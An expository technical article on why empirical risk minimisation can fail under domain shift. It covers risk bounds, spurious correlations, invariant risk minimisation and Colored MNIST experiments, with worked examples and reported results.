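# Empirical risk minimisation under domain shift: why minimising average loss can fail in new environments

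## What empirical risk minimisation optimises, and what an average leaves out

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard principle for fitting a predictive model to data, selects the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples from a given class of models. Least-squares regression and maximum likelihood are instances of ERM, and training a neural network is usually an attempt to do the same. Theory shows that if the training set is large enough for the class of models, a low average loss on the training examples implies a low average loss on new examples from the same source.

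Domain shift occurs when new examples come from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital, camera or country, and the theory does not cover that case. A model can have a very low average loss over its training sources and still depend on a pattern that holds only in those sources. The average alone does not show whether it does.

### The guarantee for a single source

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x (a photograph, say) and returns a guess f(x) at a label y ("cow"). A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; regression commonly uses the squared difference between guess and truth. The risk of f is its expected loss under the distribution P that generates inputs and labels together:

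R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed as P.

With the 0-1 loss this is just the error rate. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average over the n training examples,

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

and ERM returns the predictor that makes this as small as possible within a chosen class. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, stated the principle in this form in 1991. The theory behind it is older: von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, trace it to Russia in the 1960s.

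For a single predictor fixed before the data are seen, the empirical risk is close to the true risk by the law of large numbers. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of training examples. But ERM uses the data to choose the predictor, so this bound may not hold for the one it chooses. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of a predictor that stores the label of every training input and answers "1" to any other input. Its empirical risk is zero, but if half of all new inputs have the other label, its true risk is one half, the same as guessing.

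Restricting the class solves this problem. With m candidate predictors, the bound becomes 2m·exp(−2nε²) and holds for all of them at once. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the chance that at least one candidate has a gap of 2.5 percentage points or more is below 1%. If none does, the predictor that ERM returns has a risk within 5 points of the best candidate's, because the gap can be up to 2.5 points for each of the two.

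Infinite classes need a measure of capacity in place of m. The usual one is the VC dimension, the largest number h of points that the class can label in all 2^h possible ways. In Vapnik's bound, with probability 1 − η, every predictor in the class has a true error below its training error plus

√[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n].

A linear rule on ten features has VC dimension h = 11, so at 10,000 examples and 95% confidence the added term is about 0.098. For binary classification, finite VC dimension is also necessary. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) gives the modern form of this result, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, under which finite VC dimension, uniform closeness of the two risks and learnability by ERM are equivalent.

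These bounds hold for any P, but they assume that P stays the same between training and testing. In Vapnik's setting, the inputs come from a distribution P(x) and the labels from a conditional distribution P(y|x), both "fixed but unknown". Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list a fixed P among the assumptions of the standard setting and mention differing training and test distributions as a situation outside it. A larger n shrinks ε but does not correct for a change in P.

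### Several sources, one average

The data may come from several environments, or domains, such as hospitals, camera sites or groups of writers. Each environment e has its own joint distribution P_e of inputs and labels, and a predictor has a separate risk R_e in each. Domain generalisation is the problem of learning from several environments to predict well in a new one from which the learner had no data.

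ERM puts all the examples in one pile. If environment e supplies a share w_e of them, the quantity that ERM tries to make small is the pooled risk

R_pool(f) = Σ_e w_e R_e(f).

This is the risk under a mixture, where we choose an environment with probability w_e and then draw an example from it. The classical guarantee applies only to that mixture, not to the individual environments in it. The weights depend on how much data happened to be collected from each environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) writes the ERM objective with each environment's loss multiplied by the size of its dataset, so a camera that took ten times as many images counts ten times as much, even if its site is no more important than the others.

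How bad can one environment be when the average is good? If the loss is never negative, no term of the sum exceeds the total, so w_e R_e ≤ R_pool and hence

R_e ≤ R_pool / w_e.

An environment's risk can be at most twice the pooled risk if it supplies half the data, and at most a hundred times the pooled risk if it supplies 1%. In the second case, a model with a pooled error of 1% may be wrong on every example from that environment and right on every other example. If w_e is zero, the pooled risk places no bound on the environment's risk. Less extreme failures are common in practice. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) still describes high average accuracy with failure on subpopulations as the ordinary result of ERM on data with misleading correlations. It starts from a bird-classification benchmark on which accuracy in the worst group was 57.3%.

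The average can also mislead when every environment is well represented. Here are two predictors and two training environments of equal size:

| Predictor | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Pooled risk | Risk if the same shift happens once more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

ERM picks A by one percentage point, and would do so until environment 2 supplied more than 56% of the data. The last column follows from the linearity of risk in P. For a fixed predictor, the risk is a sum of losses weighted by probabilities, Σ P(x, y)·ℓ(f(x), y), so equal changes in the distribution produce equal changes in risk. Moving from environment 1 to environment 2 changes the distribution by P_2 − P_1 and raises A's risk by 0.16. Repeating that change gives the distribution 2P_2 − P_1, where A's risk is 2 × 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.34. B's risk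 stays the same at both steps. A might, for example, rely on a clue that points to the wrong label 2% of the time in environment 1, 18% in environment 2 and 34% under the third distribution.

This arithmetic has limits. As *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges, 2P_2 − P_1 can contain negative "probabilities", in which case no real environment corresponds to it. Extrapolating the table in the other direction, from environment 2 through environment 1 and beyond, gives A a risk of −0.14, which is impossible. B's risk is also constant only along this one line of change, and some other change might hurt B more than A.

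Whether choosing A under ERM is a mistake therefore depends on the data the model will be used on. A is slightly better if future examples come from the same half-and-half mixture, but B is much better if they resemble environment 2. The pooled figures, 0.10 and 0.11, don't show B's advantage in that case. A penalty on the variance of the risks across environments (V-REx) would favour B if its weight were large enough.

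### What changes between environments, and what stays

The standard example in this literature is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed a commercial image classifier's output on three photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the top labels included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with confidence 0.99. For one seaside picture, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of them an animal, and for another the most specific animal label was "mammal". Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) developed the example into a thought experiment. A network is trained to separate cows from camels on pictures in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It can reach a low training error by classifying green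 landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

The background here is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training environments but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration. For cows, the invariant feature would presumably be the animal's shape.

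Researchers usually classify shifts by splitting the joint distribution into P(x) and P(y|x). In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed, and in concept shift, P(y|x) changes. Which kind the beach example is depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, a person would say "cow" on sand as readily as on grass, so P(y|x) is unchanged and this is covariate shift. If the input is only the background colour, the probability of a cow given that colour has changed a great deal, so this is concept shift. A network that in effect reduces the photograph to its background therefore turns a fairly harmless covariate shift into a harmful concept shift.

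Causal language helps to say which relations should survive. A structural equation model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. For the photographs a crude version might be:

animal ← noise  
label ← function of animal and noise  
background ← function of animal and noise

Running the equations unchanged produces the observational distribution, which describes data recorded as they arise. An intervention replaces one or more equations, and the data then follow an interventional distribution. Leading the cow to the beach replaces the last equation with "background ← sand" and leaves the other two alone. This preserves the relation between animal and label but removes the one between background and label, which ran through the animal. Such changes don't require an experiment, since a country with different farming already has a different equation for the background.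 Arjovsky and colleagues treat environments as interventions on one underlying system. They allow an intervention only if the expected label given its direct causes stays the same and the label's remaining variance stays within a finite range. Without some such rule, the label's own equation could change in any way, and prediction would be hopeless.

ERM fits a model to predict well under the distribution its training data came from, whether that is the observational distribution or a mixture of a few interventional ones. If the background predicts the label slightly better than the animal does, nothing in the ERM objective favours using the animal.

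Beery and colleagues also measured how much worse a classifier does at new sites, using camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion when an animal passes. They took 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, trained a classifier on images from ten of the sites, and tested it both on other days at those sites and at nine sites it had never seen. With empty frames removed, the error was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so a change in which animals turn up probably does not explain the gap. Background may not fully explain it either. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them grew. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites, and cropping does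 not remove those differences.

A learner can sometimes discover from the training data alone that background is the unstable clue, provided the data are still labelled by where they came from. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another (Arjovsky and colleagues use these two figures), and that 10% of camels stand on grass in both. The rule "grass means cow" then has an error of 15% in the first country and 10% in the second. Suppose also that a rule based on shape has an error of 13% in each. If the data are pooled in equal amounts, the background rule has the lower error, at 12.5% against 13%. Comparing the two countries separately shows that only the background rule's error changes between them. On a coast where every cow stands on sand, that rule would be wrong 55% of the time.

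If we shuffle the photographs and split them at random into two halves, the background rule has an error of about 12.5% in each half and the shape rule about 13%. Both look stable, because shuffling makes every relation in the data look equally reliable. Shuffling is still routine, because the classical guarantee requires training and test examples from one distribution and shuffling provides them. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original NIST data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. A good test score after such a shuffle is evidence of how well the model does on that mixture, but the shuffled data can no longer show whether it would cope with a new kind of writer.

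### When minimising the average is enough

ERM is the right choice when the label depends on the input in the same way everywhere, the model class can express that dependence, and the training data cover the inputs that will turn up in use. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied maximum likelihood, which is ERM with the negative log-probability of the label as the loss. They assumed covariate shift and a parametric model class that contains the true P(y|x). They showed that, under regularity conditions, maximum likelihood on the training data with no correction for the shift is minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor. Shimodaira (2000) had shown that it was the best of a family of weighted estimators in the limit of infinite data. The newer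 result covers finite samples and all estimators.

Coverage affects the size of the remaining error. With n training examples, the excess loss in the test environment is on the order of Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the training and test inputs. Fisher information measures how much information an observation provides about the parameters. For a line through the origin with a single input, the trace is the mean square of the test inputs divided by that of the training inputs, so test inputs ten times as large require a hundred times as many examples for the same excess loss. Test inputs may lie well outside the range of the training inputs, since a correct formula still holds there. If the training inputs do not vary at all in some direction that matters, I_S has no inverse and the theorem does not apply.

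Empirical risk minimisation loses this optimality when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the correct formula. For example, a straight line fitted by least squares to y = x² has slope 1 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but slope 5 when they are spread evenly between 2 and 3, even though y depends on x in the same way. Ge and colleagues show that for misspecified models it can be better to weight each training example by how much more likely its input is in the test environment than in training. This requires knowledge of the test inputs, which is unavailable in domain generalisation. They argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct, so the well-specified case is the relevant one. That may be true, but their main theorem also requires an empirical loss with a single minimum (they have a relaxed version) and a sample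 size above a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. A neural network with more parameters than examples is far from meeting these conditions.

When the relationship between inputs and labels differs across domains, pooled ERM can at best find the predictor that is optimal for the "average" domain, as Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*. If the same classifier is optimal in every domain, this predictor does as well as a learner that knows which domain it is in. Otherwise its error is higher, and the paper gives a lower bound on the difference. Let γ be the smallest margin by which the best label beats the runner-up given a description of the domain, and let ε be the probability that the best labels under two randomly chosen descriptions disagree. A classifier that ignores the description then has an error at least γε/2 higher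 than the best one that uses it. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.3, the difference is at least 6 percentage points, however much training data is available.

Their experiments include a clear case of each kind. A large vision model classifying the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches scored 98.6% whether or not it was told the style. When the task is to predict the sentiment of sentences, each annotator is a separate domain, and annotators often disagree about the same sentence. A pooled model scored 49.1% on this task, and the same model scored 90.5% when it was also given the annotator's demographic profile. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and Group DRO, two methods designed for shift, scored 48.1% and 49.1%. Like the pooled model, they predict from the sentence alone, so they cannot give different answers for annotators who disagree about it.

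In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observe that in six of the seven image datasets they assembled, the domain changes how the images look but probably carries no information about the correct mapping from image to label. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to how the labels are made. When people label pictures by looking at them, they produce the label from the picture, and people in different places do this in much the same way. When the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the label isn't produced from the image, and the relation between the two can change across environments. They grant that ERM has "great chances of succeeding" when labels are produced from the images, provided that coverage, sample size and capacity are adequate. If some predictor in the class has zero error in every environment, aiming for zero training error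 is a sensible way to look for it, though this may take data from a great many environments.

### The worst case, and why it needs an assumption

If the average is the wrong target, the natural replacement is the worst case. Choose the predictor f that minimises

max over e in E of R_e(f),

where E is the set of environments that the model might meet. Both Arjovsky and colleagues and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* adopt this goal. All the difficulty is in E. Suppose that E contains every conceivable distribution. For any classifier there is then an environment in which each label is the opposite of what the classifier answers, and its error there is 100%. Every classifier has the same worst case and the goal ranks none of them above another. So E has to be smaller, and since the learner has no data from the test environment, the choice of E is an assumption. Gulrajani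 and Lopez-Paz make the same point about the field as a whole: each algorithm assumes that some statistical regularity carries over from training to test, and the algorithms differ in which.

The narrowest choice is to let E contain only mixtures of the training environments. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the separate risks, so it never exceeds the largest of them, and the goal is then to minimise the largest training risk, as Group DRO does. In the table above, this already selects B, whose largest risk is 0.11, over A, whose largest risk is 0.18. A broader choice adds environments that extend the differences between the training environments, like the one where A's risk was 0.34. The broadest of these choices, which motivates IRM, includes every intervention that leaves the mechanism generating the label unchanged. As E grows, a predictor must have higher risk in the familiar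 environments to keep its risk low throughout E.

Minimising the maximum risk also has a weakness, because some environments are harder than others. If one camera has a fogged lens and no classifier can get below 30% error on its pictures, the maximum is at least 0.30 whatever happens elsewhere, and minimising it may leave 29% error at sites where 5% was possible. One fix, which Arjovsky and colleagues discuss, is to subtract a baseline r_e from each environment's risk so that only avoidable error is compared, but this requires someone to supply the baselines.

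Instead of targeting the worst case, Zhu and colleagues treat environments as random draws from a population and aim for low expected risk in the next one. This suits someone who will deploy a model at hundreds of sites and can tolerate poor performance at a few, whereas someone responsible for each hospital separately would want to minimise the maximum risk. ERM is easier to justify when the goal is an average over environments, particularly if each environment counts equally rather than by the size of its dataset, but this goal assumes that the training environments are a fair sample of those to come.

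## A linear model in which ERM prefers an effect of the target to its cause

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the failure of ERM with a model small enough to solve by hand. In it, the unreliable clue is a consequence of the quantity to be predicted. The structural equations are

X1 ← Gaussian noise with variance σ²  
Y ← X1 + Gaussian noise with variance σ²  
X2 ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

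and the task is to predict Y from X1 and X2. X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect of it. One might think of Y as the severity of an infection, X1 as the patient's exposure and X2 as the reading of a laboratory test, each measured as a deviation from its usual value. The two training environments differ only in σ², which is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. Since σ² appears in two equations, the spread of the cause and the noise in Y change together.

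### What ERM fits

Take a linear predictor aX1 + bX2 and squared error as the loss. If N1, NY and N2 are the three noise terms, then X1 = N1, Y = N1 + NY and X2 = N1 + NY + N2, so the prediction error is

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)N1 + (1 − b)NY − bN2.

The noise terms are independent and have mean zero, so the expected square of the error is

R(a, b) = (1 − a − b)²σ² + (1 − b)²σ² + b².

Only the first term contains a, and a = 1 − b makes it zero. What remains, (1 − b)²σ² + b², is smallest when b = σ²(1 − b). Each environment's own best fit is therefore

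a = 1/(σ² + 1), b = σ²/(σ² + 1),

with a risk of σ²/(σ² + 1).

The effect, X2, differs from Y by noise of variance 1, while the cause, X1, differs from Y by noise of variance σ². The best fit weights each input in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so at σ² = 10 the effect gets ten times the weight of the cause. ERM gives the effect more weight here only because it is less noisy, and if σ² were below 1, the cause would get the larger weight.

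If the two environments contribute equal shares of data, the pooled risk is R(a, b) with σ² replaced by its average, 15. ERM then gives a = 1/16 and b = 15/16, with risks of about 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second. The causal predictor, a = 1 and b = 0, has risks of 10 and 20, and its pooled risk is sixteen times that of ERM's predictor. More data would only bring the estimates closer to 1/16 and 15/16. A more flexible model would not help either, because in each environment the best predictor of any form is the linear one above, which relies mainly on X2.

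The optimality result of Ge and colleagues for covariate shift does not apply here, because the distribution of Y given both inputs changes between environments. The changes show up in the coefficients when we fit each environment separately:

| Inputs used | Best fit at σ² = 10 | Best fit at σ² = 20 | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | always predict 0 | always predict 0 | 20 and 40 |
| X1 | a = 1 | a = 1 | 10 and 20 |
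| X2 | b = 0.952 | b = 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X1 and X2 | a = 0.091, b = 0.909 | a = 0.048, b = 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

The fits in the first two rows are the same in both environments, but they have the highest risks. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that a predictor with no inputs is also invariant but predicts poorly, so constancy alone isn't enough. Their method, IRM, looks for features that combine constancy with low risk. In the last row, b changes by only about 0.043, but with 1,000 examples from each environment that is nearly four standard errors, so an analyst who analysed the environments separately would probably notice it.

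### What happens when the effect changes

Suppose that in a new environment X2 is always 0 and σ² is 10. In the infection example, this could be a hospital that never runs the test and records a zero. ERM's predictor becomes X1/16, and its risk is (15/16)² × 10 + 10, or about 18.8, which is only slightly lower than the risk of 20 from predicting 0 for every patient. The causal predictor's risk is 10, the same as in the first training environment.

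If X2 is instead 10^6 for everyone, ERM's predictor adds 937,500 to every prediction, so its mean squared error is about 880 billion, while the causal predictor's is still 10.

Both of these environments satisfy the rule that Arjovsky and colleagues set for interventions, which permits any change to the equations for X1 and X2. They conclude that only the causal predictor has finite worst-case risk over all permitted environments, and they argue for this by letting X2 go to infinity. That forces b = 0 but not a = 1, because the error still contains (1 − a)X1. Forcing a = 1 requires letting X1 go to infinity as well, which the rule also permits, so the conclusion holds.

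### Why reweighting the environments does not help

Weighting the environments unequally changes b only slightly. If the first environment has weight w and the second 1 − w, the average noise variance is v = 10w + 20(1 − w), and the best fit has b = v/(v + 1). As w falls from 1 to 0, b rises from 10/11 (about 0.909) to 20/21 (about 0.952).

Group DRO, which minimises the larger of the two risks, does slightly worse than ERM here. In the formula for R(a, b), σ² multiplies a sum of squares, so no predictor has a lower risk in the second environment than in the first. Group DRO therefore minimises the risk in the second environment, which gives b = 20/21. With X2 held at 0 and σ² = 10, this predictor's risk is 19.1, compared with 18.8 for ERM.

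Subtracting baselines from the risks does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the variance of Y in each environment as one possible baseline, which is 20 in the first and 40 in the second. With these baselines, the first environment determines the solution, and b is 10/11.

They prove a general proposition that explains why these attempts stay within the same range. Suppose that f* minimises the largest value of R_e(f) − r_e over the training environments, where r_e is the baseline. This is the same as minimising a number M subject to R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every e. Under the usual differentiability and regularity conditions for constrained optimisation, there are non-negative multipliers λ_e such that

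Σ_e λ_e ∇R_e(f*) = 0.

This equation makes f* a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks. The baselines are constants, so they drop out of the gradient and can affect the solution only through the weights. In the linear model the risks are convex, so every such stationary point is a minimum of the weighted average. Worst-case training on these two environments therefore cannot take b outside the range from 10/11 to 20/21, whatever the baselines. For a neural network the proposition is weaker, because a stationary point need not be a minimum.

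Requiring equal risks, as V-REx does in the limit of a large penalty weight, gives a = 0 and b = 1 in this model, which ignores the cause completely. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that any method that infers causes from equal risks needs the causal predictor to have the same risk in every domain. This model violates that condition.

Adding a different kind of training environment would help. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), which extends the example, claims that no algorithm that purely minimises training error would work in this setting. This is true if X2 follows the same equation in every training environment. But if we add a third environment of equal size, with σ² = 10 and X2 held at 1,000, plain ERM on all three sets b to about 0.00003 and a to almost exactly 1. ERM fails on the original two environments because X2 is equally reliable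 in both, and no choice of weights can make up for that.

### When the effect is the better choice

As long as X2 keeps its equation, ERM's predictor has a risk of (σ² + 225)/256 and the causal predictor has a risk of σ², so ERM's is lower whenever σ² exceeds about 0.88. At σ² = 1,000, far outside the training range, the two risks are 4.8 and 1,000. At σ² = 0.1 they are 0.88 and 0.1, so the causal predictor's risk is lower, but by less than one unit. Arjovsky and colleagues write that worst-case training gives predictors that work well for σ between 10 and 20, while IRM's work well for all σ. If "well" means a low squared error, this is hard to accept, because changing σ² alone raises the risk of ERM's predictor very little.

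ERM does worse than the causal predictor only if X2 itself changes, and mild changes are not enough. At σ² = 10, if the laboratory test only became noisier, its noise variance would have to rise from 1 to more than 11 before the causal predictor outperformed ERM.

For someone who wants a low expected squared error, the choice of predictor depends on how X2 might change and how likely that change is. Suppose σ² is 10 and X2 will either behave as before or be stuck at 0. The causal predictor is then the better choice only if the probability of X2 being stuck is above about 51%. If the alternative is instead X2 = 10^6, a probability of about one in 100 billion is enough. The example's most dramatic number comes from this second case, which a simple range check on the inputs would catch. The first case is easy to imagine, since a hospital might not run the test. Someone who wants to minimise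 the worst-case error would choose the causal predictor in both cases, provided they think the change is possible at all.

Real data give some support to using every input. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, took 16 prediction tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and selected for each the features that have a causal influence on the target. They found that models using all features were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones on every task, both in the training domain and in new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain.

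*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some of the non-causal features were stable across these domains, so models that used them did better. It also points out that the relation between several of the supposedly causal features and the target changed. On this reading, the experiments show that the assumptions behind causal generalisation failed in these datasets, but do not test what happens when those assumptions hold. That is a fair limit on the result, but a practitioner would still need to know in advance which features are stable. The three-variable model is consistent with both positions, since an effect of the target predicts it very well until the equation that generates the effect changes.

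### Invariant causal prediction

Before IRM, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presented a statistical method for finding stable relations. It assumes that Y is a linear function of some set S* of inputs plus noise, with the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. The noise must also be independent of the inputs in S*. In a linear structural equation model, the direct causes of Y form such a set as long as no intervention acts on Y itself.

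Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the inputs for this property and returns only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, S* passes with probability at least 95%, and when it passes, the output cannot contain anything outside S*. The method may still miss real causes. With data from a single environment, the empty subset is valid, so the method normally returns nothing, which is the right answer when there is no variation to learn from.

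Testing every subset takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) replaces the search with a continuous optimisation problem. In its illustrative example, the causal model has a risk of exactly 1 in every environment.

In the model with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, that condition fails because the noise in Y doubles, so the guarantee does not apply. The correct subset, X1 alone, has the same coefficient in both environments but residual variances of 10 and 20, so the test should reject it. With enough data, the test rejects the other three subsets too, leaving none. With only about 100 examples per environment, however, a standard test would usually detect the doubled variance for the empty subset and for X1, but would usually miss the slight drift in the two subsets that contain X2. Those two would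 pass, and the procedure would report their intersection, X2, as a cause of Y, although it is an effect.

How much this matters depends on how often the target's noise changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues allow such changes because these changes occur in real problems and don't affect the best prediction from the causes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes the stricter assumption that there are no interventions on Y, and argues that this is not overly restrictive.

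### The ten-dimensional simulations

Arjovsky and colleagues then compared ERM, invariant causal prediction and IRM on a larger version of the model, in which X1 and X2 have ten dimensions each and Gaussian random weights connect them to Y. They varied three things, which gives eight setups. A hidden ten-dimensional variable either influenced X1, Y and X2 or was absent. The learner received either the original inputs or a version scrambled by an orthogonal matrix, which mixes causes and effects together. Either the noise in Y or the noise in X2 had variance e², which changed between environments, while the other had variance 1. Each experiment drew 1,000 samples from the three training environments, e = 0.2, 2 and 5, and IRM used the e = 5 environment to choose its penalty weight.

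The experiment measured how well each method recovered the coefficients, using the average squared error of the estimated weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. In most setups IRM was orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM. The paper gives ERM's results only as bars on a logarithmic scale. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs as causes, so it had small errors on the effects and large ones on the causes.

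These scores do not measure prediction error. ERM would have had lower prediction error than the causal predictor in any environment where X2 was still the more accurate clue to Y. ERM's weight on the effect also depends heavily on which noise varies. With one cause, one effect, all connecting weights equal to 1 and no hidden variable, the risk formula gives a weight of about 0.91 when the noise in Y varies over these three environments. The weight is only about 0.09 when the noise in X2 varies instead, so ERM is already close to the causal predictor. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, also find that how ERM compares with invariant risk minimisation depends on how the data are generated.

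*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reran the simulations with seven trials each. In the setups without a hidden variable, IRM's mean squared errors ranged from below 0.001 to about 0.1, but the rerun left out ERM. The original paper calls a setup "homoskedastic" when the noise in Y varies across environments, whereas the rerun uses the word when the noise does not vary.

IRM's success on this family of problems did not extend to all simple linear ones. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), who include three of the four people who proposed IRM, tested three recent alternatives to ERM on six small linear problems, and none passed all six. Poor tuning may explain some of these failures. In *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery*, De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo solved one of the six with established algorithms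 just by choosing better hyperparameters.

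## Colored MNIST: a classifier that learns colour instead of shape

Colored MNIST is a synthetic image dataset in which every handwritten digit is either red or green. During training, the colour predicts the label better than the shape of the digit does, and at test time it usually points to the wrong label. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it together with IRM. The dataset has the same causal structure as their linear model, since the digit influences the label and the label influences the colour, but a neural network has to learn both colour and shape from the pixels.

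### Construction

The original MNIST images are grey. Each one goes through four steps:

1. The image gets a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. With probability 0.25, this label flips. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. A colour code starts out equal to the final label and then flips with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
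4. The digit becomes red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

According to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), each training environment has 25,000 images of 14 × 14 pixels with two colour channels.

Some labels are flipped before the images are coloured, so the colour is based on the noisy label rather than the digit. In the second training environment, about 90% of red images have the label 1, but only about 70% of them show a digit from 5 to 9.

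### Two rules for the same images

One simple rule answers 1 for red and 0 for green. Another reads the digit perfectly and ignores the colour. Their error rates follow directly from the flipping probabilities:

| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Training average | Worst training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 90% |
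| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

ERM selects colour because its average training error is 15%, compared with 25% for shape. Minimising the largest training risk also selects colour, because its largest error is 20%, still below 25%. As in the linear model, reweighting the environments does not help, because every weighted average of 20% and 10% is below 25%.

Even when a classifier can use both colour and shape, the most accurate rule on the pooled training data gives the same answer as colour on every image. This is because when the two disagree, the odds that colour is right are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75, or about 1.9 to 1.

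The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its error rate differs between the two environments. The rate is 10 percentage points higher in the first environment than in the second, and a further 70 points higher in the test environment.

### What trained networks do

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and repeated each experiment ten times. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* added a result for worst-case training that treats the two environments as the groups. The accuracies below are means with standard deviations.

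| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| Worst-case training | 88.9 ± 0.3% | 22.3 ± 4.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is higher than the 85% that the best rule would get on fresh images from the same environments, so the network must have memorised some of the noise. Its test accuracy is higher than the colour rule's 10%. A network that followed shape on about 11% of the images where the clues conflict, and colour on the rest, would score about the same as ERM on the test. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) found two distinct clusters, one for each colour, in the internal features of a network trained with ERM on this task.

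On grey images, these networks came within two percentage points of the maximum possible accuracy, so they can learn shape from this amount of data. ERM fails on the coloured images because colour predicts the label better than shape does in training.

IRM's training accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy is about 50 points higher. V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks, reached 68.7% test accuracy. IRM's test accuracy is still about four points below its training accuracy, so it probably still depends somewhat on colour. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reported worst-case risks of about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for Group DRO and 0.65 for IRM over target environments with a different colour assignment. If these are error rates, IRM does worse than guessing in its worst environment.

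### The groups used in worst-case training

Worst-case training failed in the table because it used the two environments as its groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports much better results for Group DRO on a version of the dataset. When colour and label agreed 80% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 73.1% for Group DRO and 30.9% for ERM. At 95% agreement, the figures were 70.7% and 10.1%.

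A different choice of groups probably explains this. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of them, whereas the shape rule's worst-group error is 25%. Minimising worst-group error therefore favours shape. The benchmark in *GRIT* (2025) instead forms four groups from the label and the training source. The colour rule's error is 10% or 20% in each of those groups, so worst-case training should favour colour again.

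Grouping images by colour requires someone to suspect colour in advance, whereas IRM requires only the environment each image came from. Grouping by colour also requires enough images that contradict the correlation between colour and label. When the two agreed in 99% of images, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 38.7%.

### Hyperparameters chosen on the test environment

The invariance results in the table depend on hyperparameters chosen with test data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose settings for ERM arbitrarily. The search had 50 trials, according to *Fishr* (2021). Both the Fishr and V-REx experiments reused the selected IRM settings.

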